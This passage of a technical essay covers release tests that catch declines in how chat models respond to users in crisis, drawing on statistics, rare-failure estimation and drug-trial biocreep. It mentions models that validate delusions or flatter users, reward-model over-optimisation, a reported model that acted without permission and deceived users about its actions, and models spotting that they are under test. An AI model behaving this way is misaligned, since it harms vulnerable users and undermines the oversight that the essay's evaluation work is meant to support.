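These false alarms can hide how badly a model handles real crises. If it failed in all 95 detected crises but handled every other flagged conversation well, reviewers who scored them all would still find that it did well more than 95% of the time. Clinicians would have to pick out the real crises before scoring the responses. Reading all 2,093 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 174 hours.

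A second detector that was equally accurate and made independent errors would confirm about 90 of the 95 crises and only 40 of the 1,998 false alarms, so 69% of the remaining alarms would be correct. If it made the same mistakes as the first detector, the figure would stay at 4.5%.

Grading errors create a similar problem even when every conversation is a real crisis. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the judge models caught 77–85% of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unprotective replies but also flags 5% of protective ones. If the true failure rate rises from 1% to 11%, the measured rate rises from 5.8% to 13.3%, so an elevenfold increase looks like little more than a doubling.

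If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the estimate by subtracting 5 percentage points and dividing by 0.75. But the error rates may change when the model is updated. An update that teaches the model to add a helpline number to a harmful reply could make the judge miss more failures, which would make the old correction wrong.

### When several methods share a grader

A company might expect several safeguards to multiply its protection. Suppose a cost model, a judge that selects anchor data and a release test each miss 20% of unprotective replies. The table shows how many of these replies all three would miss.

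| Relationship between their mistakes | Unprotective replies missed by all three |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| Half of each grader's misses come from a shared blind spot | 10% |
| All three use the same grader | 20% |

Adding safeguards that use the same grader doesn't reduce the 20%. Training can make matters worse. The cost model misjudged the reply that confirmed the man's delusion but added a helpline number, and training made that reply more common. If the judge for the anchor data had the same weakness, it could label that reply as preferred, and the release test would then pass it too.

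Judges from different companies may not be independent. If two judges copied the clinicians' consensus some of the time and otherwise chose ratings at random, their chance-corrected agreement with each other would be about the product of each judge's agreement with the clinicians. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o in Bentley and colleagues' study, that is 0.82 × 0.81, or 0.66. Their actual agreement was 0.87, and the other pairs of judges also agreed more than predicted. Some of the extra agreement could come from mistakes by the clinicians that the judges avoided. But the judges probably also share errors, perhaps because they learned from similar text and apply the rubric's wording in similar ways.

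*Between Help and Harm* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score 30,660 replies to users in crisis three times each, and the scores barely changed between runs. The replies came from five models, including GPT-4o-mini itself, and it rated between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's replies harmful. Repeating the scoring showed that the scores contain little random error, but it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini missed the same kind of harmful reply every time.

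Bentley and colleagues advise against relying on a single model or model family to judge itself and suggest pooling several judges. Clinicians who check a fresh sample of replies shouldn't be the ones who wrote the training labels. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach in advance, and sending replies they disagree on for closer human review instead of averaging the scores. Reviewers also need freedom to report faults outside the training rubric. Otherwise, if the rubric covers only single replies, they may pass thirty sympathetic messages without noting that the user was never asked about his medication.

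## Regression tests that can block a release

A release gate is a test that a candidate model must pass before a company deploys it. KL penalties, cost limits and anchor data act on the model during training, whereas a gate only determines whether the resulting model can be deployed. A gate therefore works however the company made the update, even if the only change was a new system prompt.

Monitoring can use the same tests as a release gate, but a bad result doesn't stop the release. A company that measures a decline, publishes it and ships anyway is only monitoring its model. In its account of the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

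### The parts of a gate

A gate for crisis conversations needs five parts:

- a fixed set of crisis conversations that no training run has used;
- the current model's results on the same set, from the same grader;
- a tolerated loss, which is how much worse than the current model the candidate may be;
- a decision rule that turns the results into a pass or a fail and allows for chance;
- someone entitled to say no, preferably a person whose job doesn't depend on the product's growth.

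Before anyone sees the test results, the company should decide how large a loss it will tolerate and what rule it will use to block a release. Otherwise good ratings can outweigh testers' unease, as they did with HH.

### How many conversations to test

A model that passes every test may still fail in use. If it fails in a share $p$ of crises, its chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Passing all of 3,000 tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. At a rate of 0.1%, a million crisis conversations would include an expected 1,000 failures.

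The bound holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose the company wrote 300 scenarios and sampled ten replies to each. If a scenario either always or never draws an unprotective reply, nine of the ten samples add no information, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

Comparing two models takes a different calculation. To detect a rise in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each model needs about

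$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

test conversations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real.

| Fall in the protective rate | Crisis conversations needed per model |
|---|---|
| 99% to 89% | 85 |
| 99% to 97% | 765 |
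| 99% to 98% | 2,300 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 23,500 |

A set of 100 conversations would catch the drop to 89% most of the time, but it would catch the drop to 97% less than one time in five, even though that drop triples the number of failures.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for a crisis set because it contains so few crises. An A/B test of 100,000 ordinary conversations would include about 100, or 50 per model if the company splits the traffic evenly. If one model responds protectively in 99% of crises and the other in 97%, the expected numbers of failures are 0.5 and 1.5. To get 765 crises per model, the test would have to cover about 1.5 million conversations, and the company would still have to find the crises among them. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that online measurements of sensitive conversations have "wide error bars" because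 bad replies are so rare and A/B tests are relatively small.

### Showing that the candidate is no worse

Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally safe. Suppose the current model fails in 3 of 300 crisis conversations and the candidate fails in 6. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.31, so the company could report that the models perform comparably. But the 95% upper bound on the increase is 2.6 percentage points, so the candidate could easily be failing three times as often. If a rule blocks only statistically significant declines, a company can pass more easily by running a smaller test.

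Non-inferiority testing, which drug trials use to compare a new treatment with an established one, puts the burden of proof on the candidate. The company chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest loss it will tolerate, and ships only if

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} - \hat{p}_{\text{old}} + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < \delta$$

where $\hat{p}$ is each model's measured failure rate and SE is the standard error of the difference. With a margin of one point, the candidate that failed 6 times in 300 doesn't pass.

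A tighter margin requires more test conversations. If both models really fail 1% of the time, giving the candidate an 80% chance of passing takes about 306 conversations per model with a margin of two points, 1,224 with a margin of one, and 4,900 with a margin of half a point. At these sample sizes, the gate still blocks one in five equally good candidates. Cutting that to one in ten takes about 1,700 conversations per model at the one-point margin. A company that finds these delays intolerable will be tempted to widen the margin, which is a reason to set it early.

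Running both models on the same conversations can reduce the number of conversations needed to detect a regression. Conversations where both models succeed or both fail don't affect the difference in failure rates, so the analysis can focus on those where only one fails. Suppose that in 300 conversations the current model fails 3 times and the candidate fails 9 times, including the same 3. The candidate is then the one that fails in all six conversations where the results differ. If the models were equally good, a split this lopsided would happen only about 3% of the time, which is the p-value. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of 8%.

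With this kind of overlap, about 385 shared conversations, half the earlier figure, are enough to detect the fall from 99% to 97%. This reduction disappears if failures are random, because the two models will then rarely fail on the same prompt.

A complete gate might test both models on the same 1,500 crisis conversations. It might require the candidate's pass rate to be at least 98% and no more than one point below the current model's, with 95% confidence on each test. Suppose the current model fails 15 conversations and the candidate fails 20, including 10 that both fail. The measured loss is 0.33 points and its upper bound is 0.76, which is within the one-point margin. The upper bound on the candidate's failure rate is just over 1.9%, which is within the 2% limit. If the candidate failed 24 conversations with the same overlap, the bounds would be about 1.1 points and 2.2%, and it would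 fail both tests. The two results differ by only four failures, so a few grading errors could easily reverse the decision. Clinicians should read every conversation on which the two models differ.

### Picking the best of many checkpoints

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a company will naturally submit the one that scores best. If it chooses that checkpoint using the gate's own test set, the gate becomes much easier to pass.

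In the earlier example, a model with a true protective rate of 97% had a 19% chance of failing at most once in 100 conversations. If a gate allows one failure and the company tests ten such checkpoints with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 89%, and with twenty it is 99%. Checkpoints from the same run tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase is smaller.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of conversations and run the release-blocking tests on another. HC-RLHF divides its prompts this way. It also uses a pessimistic limit during training, which Chittepu and colleagues explain as a guard against the overconfidence that comes from evaluating repeatedly on the same prompts.

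Even a sealed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers adjust a failed candidate and try again, and after enough attempts one will pass by luck. A company could plan for five attempts and divide the 5% risk among them, so that each has to meet a 99% confidence level. Each attempt would then need about 4,600 conversations without a failure, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The company could also write new conversations after each failure, which is safer if the developers have read the old ones.

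### Estimating failures too rare to count

A test set of ordinary size can't measure a failure rate of one in 100,000, but several methods estimate such rates without grading hundreds of thousands of replies.

A prompt that draws a safe reply in a test can still have a small chance of drawing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for every test prompt, then use the ten most dangerous prompts to predict the highest chance in a much larger set. The prediction assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest chance falls as a power of the number of prompts, as it does in their data.

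For example, suppose the worst of 100 crisis prompts has a 0.1% chance of an unprotective reply and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so ten times as many prompts cut the value by a third. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.0, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have about a 13% chance.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time for misuse, and 72% of the time across a wider range of settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are the dangerous errors for a release test because they can let an unsafe model pass.

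The experiments covered instructions for dangerous substances and choices such as seeking power, and the forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test set. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Crisis role plays written by clinicians don't meet that assumption, so a company would need real conversations, with proper privacy protection, to use this method well.

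Importance sampling estimates the chance of failure on a single prompt. The researcher samples from a less safe version of the model, where failures are common, and then weights each failure by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $q$ is the less safe version and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 replies and the less safe version fails 20% of the time. In 500 samples from the less safe version, about 100 are failures. If each has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate of the original model's failure rate is 0.0001, which is correct. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would show no failures 95% of the time.

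Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the less safe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Their estimates for harmful requests, sycophancy and hallucination matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also show why one reply per prompt isn't enough. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once with its most likely wording, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply.

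Some of those may be grading errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, then 63% of prompts sampled 10,000 times would get at least one flag even if every reply were safe. Such errors also limit how well any automated grader can measure very rare crisis failures.

Because the company has the model from before and after a preference update, it can use the difference between them to make rare failures common enough to measure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) exaggerate the change in token probabilities between two versions of a model, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extrapolate back to the real models. With up to about 1,000 labelled replies, ALE estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

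Reichherzer and colleagues reverse a fine-tune that made failures rarer. A company worried about a preference update could treat the reference model as the safer version and extrapolate past the candidate in the direction of the update. If the reference fails in 1% of crises and the candidate in 2%, the odds of failure double with each further step the size of the update. Four steps past the candidate, failures would reach about 25% if there were only two possible replies, and a test of 100 conversations would show them clearly.

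Nobody appears to have tried this on crisis replies. The running example in the ALE paper is a single line of code, which a program can reliably check. On longer code, where failures took several forms, reweighting the amplified failures sometimes produced large errors. Extrapolating from the trend in those failures avoided the worst errors. Unprotective replies also take many forms, so extrapolation is probably the better choice.

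Other methods do not need a less safe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of the computation to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. To judge such estimates, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules that can be adjusted to penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which is useful because underestimating a rare harm is usually worse.

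### What companies test before release

OpenAI publishes the most detail about wellbeing tests. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The GPT-5.1 addendum, published that November, reports that the new Instant model did slightly worse than its October predecessor on both added tests. Early online measurements suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further.

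By August 2026, the tests included long conversations with simulated users who respond to the model's replies, and a separate set for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's update, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced. The table shows the share of replies in the simulated conversations that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change in failure rate |
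|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 0.9% to 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 1.1% to 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 3.3% to 9.9% |

The decline on self-harm in long conversations was statistically significant, but OpenAI released the model, saying that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. On the standard self-harm test, which scores only a final reply, the models scored almost the same (93.7% and 93.4%), so a release test without long conversations would have missed the decline.

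OpenAI had some grounds for its decision. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so these failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The new model also made about 60% fewer factual errors, and its score on eating disorders among under-18s rose from 63.5% to 80.8%. But an online experiment that includes few crises can easily miss a threefold increase in failures, and OpenAI doesn't say how many its experiment included.

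OpenAI calls models comparable when it finds no statistically significant difference between them, so it treats the other two results as broadly unchanged. Yet measured failures on emotional reliance more than tripled. Reliably detecting a change of that size would take about 480 independent replies per model, and more if many came from the same conversation. None of the three results would pass a non-inferiority rule with a one-point margin.

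OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. It also describes new alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, but gives no equivalent rule for wellbeing.

Anthropic also reports wellbeing results in its system cards, but it doesn't appear to have published a score that would stop a release.

In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond what users had asked for and acted without permission, and it was more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it had done, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The reasons for the delay were unrelated to wellbeing.

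In the closest case on wellbeing, OpenAI postponed an adult mode for ChatGPT after its advisers warned that users could become emotionally dependent on it, according to Dagens' *Sexy suicide coach*. The decision rested on expert judgement about a planned feature and doesn't seem to have involved a regression test of a new model.

No company appears to have publicly reported that a wellbeing regression test blocked a release. Such cases may exist, since a company has little reason to announce a candidate that it rejected and retrained. The public record does include two OpenAI releases that went ahead despite measured declines.

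### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots regulate the running service more than the release of a model. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

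New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025. Neither law requires a company to compare an update with the previous model or to withhold an update that performs worse. The annual count of referrals wouldn't reveal a decline, because it also depends on how many users were in crisis and how many false alarms the detector raised.

A company could still find a gate legally useful. If someone sues after an update, records of a test with a fixed margin would help show that the company took its protocol seriously. But if the model failed the test and the company released it anyway, the records would help show that it didn't.

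### Failures without a test

A release gate catches only the failures its designers thought of. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released HH, so no sycophancy threshold could have blocked the model. A crisis test set might check whether a model confirms a user's delusion that newsreaders are addressing him, but it would miss an update that taught the model to question him about the newsreaders every evening with warm fascination.

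Test sets drawn from past failures are also biased. OpenAI builds its hardest tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. These tests cover the old models' weaknesses thoroughly but omit any new ones in the candidate, so they tend to make the candidate look better than it is.

The objection is weaker for regressions than for safety in general, because a gate mainly has to check that an update has kept known protective behaviours, which developers can list in advance. It is hard to foresee every bad reply to the man, but much easier to check that the model still asks about his medication and encourages him to stay in touch with his sister.

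A company can also look for changes it hasn't listed. It could compute the KL divergence on each crisis prompt and have clinicians read, without a rubric, the replies where the models differ most. Exaggerating the update, as in ALE, could show how it is changing the model before the change is large enough to appear in normal replies. Experienced testers also need the power to block a release on judgement alone.

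Even a broad test may not represent what users will see. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A model may easily recognise a scripted crisis as a test.

Some failures will therefore appear only in real use, and a gradual rollout limits how many people they affect. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and gives the candidate model 1% of them. The candidate would handle about 1,000 crisis conversations a day, enough to detect a fall in protective replies from 99% to 97% within a day if the company could find and grade them all. By then, about 20 more people in crisis would have received an unprotective reply than under the old model, which a crisis test set would have prevented if it had caught the same fall before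 release.

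## Small losses over many updates

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. At that pace, a chat model would go through twenty in four years. A release gate that compares each candidate with the model it replaces limits the loss in each update but not the total loss. If every release is one percentage point worse than the last, the share of crises that get a protective reply falls from 99% to 79% after twenty releases.

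The gate's rule determines how easily that could happen. If a company tests 300 crisis conversations per model and blocks only statistically significant declines, the first one-point loss passes about 83% of the time. Later ones pass more often because higher failure rates make the results noisier. The chance that all twenty releases pass is roughly one in four.

A non-inferiority test is much stricter, because it passes a candidate only if there is enough evidence that its loss is within a set margin. With a one-point margin, a candidate that is one point worse passes only 5% of the time. But with about 1,200 conversations per model, a candidate 0.3 points worse than a model that scores 99% passes about half the time. Twenty losses of that size would lower the score to 93%, raising the failure rate from 1% to 7%.

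OpenAI's recent releases show how comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide an earlier decline. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's safety evaluations, but Sol had done worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on long self-harm conversations. A model could therefore match Sol and still do much worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on those conversations.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug B can be slightly worse than drug A and still pass a non-inferiority trial. If researchers then compare drug C only with B, C can be slightly worse than B and pass too. Statisticians call this accumulated loss biocreep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the one before, much as software companies do.

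*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of eleven trials. The first compared a drug with placebo, and the other ten compared new drugs with an approved one. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's estimated advantage over placebo. When each drug's effect stayed constant between trials, at most 6% of chains approved an ineffective drug. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily, that figure reached 16%, and larger trials reduced it only to 10%.

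Those simulations drew new drugs from a fixed pool. In another set, new drugs clustered slightly below the current standard, and the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug rose from 0% to 23%. Chat models resemble this case more closely, since companies usually develop each release from the last.

Trial designers try to keep successive comparisons tied to the original evidence. Gladstone and Vach (2014) report in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* that regulators ask for the narrower of two margins. One preserves part of the standard drug's effect over placebo, typically at least half, and the other is the largest loss that doctors would accept. The researchers used the margins from 174 real trials to simulate which treatments would be approved. If 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard, a treatment approved under the median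 trial design had a 56% chance of being worse.

For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins partly on the comparison drug's placebo-controlled trials. This relies on the constancy assumption, that the drug works as well in today's patients as it did in the old trials. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) warns that departures from this assumption can invalidate a trial's conclusions. A new placebo group would test it directly, but *Through the looking glass* notes that giving patients a placebo is often unethical when an effective treatment exists.

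An easier option for a company with a chat model is to keep the original and run it on the current test conversations with the current grader, which puts no users at risk.

### The same drift under a KL penalty

A KL penalty toward the previous release limits how far each update moves the model, but not how far the model ends up from the first one. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence between the first and last models can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive releases. Suppose every crisis reply is either protective or unprotective, and the protective rate falls from 99% to 79% over twenty updates, at one percentage point per update. The divergences between successive releases are each below 0.004 nats and add up to 0.017 nats, but the divergence between the last model and the first is 0.46 nats, 27 times the sum.

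The closed form for the optimal policy shows how this happens. If each update uses the same reward and takes the previous release as its reference, then after $n$ updates

$$\pi_n \;\propto\; \pi_{n-1}\, e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{n r/\beta}$$

Twenty updates with a $\beta$ of 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one update with a $\beta$ of 0.005. The table assumes that the first model gives an unprotective, validating reply 1% of the time and that this reply has a reward advantage of only 0.05.

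| Updates | Its chance with the previous release as reference | Its chance with the first model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 1.6% |

In practice, the reward changes between updates, so some of its errors may cancel out. But a preference that users in crisis hold consistently, such as wanting to hear that a delusion is real, would shift the model in the same direction with each update.

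### Fifteen versions at Meta

Companies rarely publish what happened over a long series of updates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the Meta model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight over the next nine months.

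For each version, annotators judged which responses to recent conversations were more engaging, and Meta trained reward models on their choices. Meta started with supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 70B, then applied DPO and reinforcement learning. It then ran a week-long A/B test, typically giving the new model 10% of traffic. The largest gains for a single version were 8.8% in engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) and 19.4% in engagement depth (how much active users used it).

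Each release is trained from Llama, so it doesn't inherit the previous release's weights. But its training data includes responses written by Meta's earlier models and their conversations with users, so behaviours can still pass from one version to the next. The reference for the KL penalty also changes, because it is an average of the starting model and later checkpoints, weighted towards recent ones. If the model drifts at a steady pace, this average stays a constant distance behind it, and the penalty stops growing even as the model moves further from its starting point.

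Version 12 was the clearest failure. Breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, although one reward model scored the new responses very highly. The table shows how often the reward models scored each version's responses higher than the previous version's.

| Version | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
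| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised the reward model, so they capped win rates at 65% and considered 60% ideal. They write that later versions stayed within the cap, but version 14 exceeded it and still did well. Version 11 had also done well with a win rate above 65%, before the cap existed. Version 12 stands out more for the gap between its two win rates than for how high either one was.

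The cap also limits only individual updates. If a single Bradley-Terry scale described every version, eight updates that each won 60% of the reward model's comparisons with the previous version would produce a model that won 96% of its comparisons with the original.

Meta also trained models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or whether the user would continue the conversation. Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, for these reasons:

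- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so the predictor rewards sycophancy.
- The ratio of positive to negative signals differs between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so the predictor can score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the response.
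- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The bias against questions would be especially harmful in a crisis, where a good reply may need to ask whether the person is safe. Meta used the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation only to help rank candidate responses for supervised training. This exploits errors in the predictions less than reinforcement learning would, but it still favours responses with high predicted scores.

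Nie and colleagues say that Meta deployed only versions that passed automated safety evaluations and a review by testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour. They report how often each version refused harmless requests in user traffic, which fell from 48.8% for version 9 to 20.4% for version 15. They don't report rates of safety violations or any results on users in crisis. Fewer refusals of harmless requests could mean that the model's judgement improved, or that it became more permissive in general. Their other measures of tone have the same problem, because a reply that confirmed the man's belief that newsreaders were addressing him could count as cooperative, positive and free of preaching.

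Nie and colleagues report a gradual loss in a skill Meta wasn't trying to improve. On MBPP, a test of basic programming, the score fell from 70.0% for version 8 to 55.8% for version 14. The first two declines were 0.2 and 0.8 points, small enough to look harmless. Programming matters little to a social chatbot, and some of the movement is probably noise. But Nie and colleagues found that temporary declines usually recovered within a few versions when the team monitored them and had a way to fix them, so the same recovery can't be expected for a protective behaviour that nobody tracks.

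### What to compare each release with

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates repeated updates to a medical classifier. To be approved, an update had to improve either sensitivity or specificity and lose no more than five points on the other. In one simulation, the proposed updates slowly got worse. In another, they improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved model.

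| Rule for approving an update | Slow decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new model only with the last one allowed biocreep, the build-up of small losses over successive updates. Using only the first model for comparison prevented this but let later models lose much of what earlier updates had gained, while comparing with every approved model avoided both problems. The error budget limited the expected number of bad approvals in any window of fifteen rounds to 0.2.

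The error budget slowed good updates a little. When every candidate was four points better than the current model, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under the error budget and 77.1% under the rule based only on the last model. Feng and colleagues add that their error-controlling rules can't keep errors in check indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. They mostly assumed a stable patient population, but the users of a chat model are unlikely to stay the same.

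A cumulative loss budget limits the total decline over a longer period, for instance to one point a year. Dividing it equally among five updates would leave each a margin of 0.2 points, and each test would need about 30,600 crisis conversations per model, compared with 1,224 for a one-point margin. Adding up the measured losses doesn't work well either, because their errors accumulate. If each has a standard error of 0.4 points and the errors are independent, the sum of twenty has a standard error of 1.8. Comparing each candidate with the model from the start of the year, using the whole one-point margin, is more accurate and needs fewer conversations.

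A standard that only rises would also protect later gains. After GPT-5's large improvement on psychosis and mania in October 2025, a gate tied to the August version would have let a later release lose the whole gain. But a company that always adopts the best measured score as its standard will sometimes adopt a lucky one. If twenty models each truly fail 1% of the time, the best of them will typically show about six failures in 1,224 conversations instead of the expected twelve. Feng and colleagues tested a safer version, which raises the benchmark only when a new model proves superior to the old one.

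Adding test conversations after each incident helps the gate catch failures that its designers missed. The new cases need their own limit, because if a company adds ten to a set of 1,500, an update that fails all ten raises the overall failure rate by only 0.7 points. The company also has to rerun the older models on the enlarged set, because their saved scores no longer apply. An absolute limit can also lose its meaning when the measure behind it changes. Safe RLHF trained a new cost model in each of its three rounds, so the same cost may not have meant the same amount of harm each time.

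A single gate can combine these remedies by testing a candidate against the first model, the best proven model and the last release. A KL penalty usually has only one reference model, so the choice matters more, and a fixed reference keeps pulling later models back towards its mistakes. The first model gave the woman thinking about ending her life a curt reply ten times as often as a warm one. Suppose an update guided by clinicians reverses that ratio, and the next update uses ratings from users who like both replies equally. If the first model is the reference for that next update, the penalty undoes the improvement, because the optimum again makes the curt reply ten times as likely. Using the improved model as the reference keeps the warm reply ten times as likely at the optimum.

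A company can avoid both kinds of error by keeping its reference model fixed through ordinary updates and replacing it only after clinicians confirm, using new crisis conversations, that a newer model protects people better. This takes more work than updating the reference automatically, and the penalty would preserve any fault the clinicians miss until the next review.
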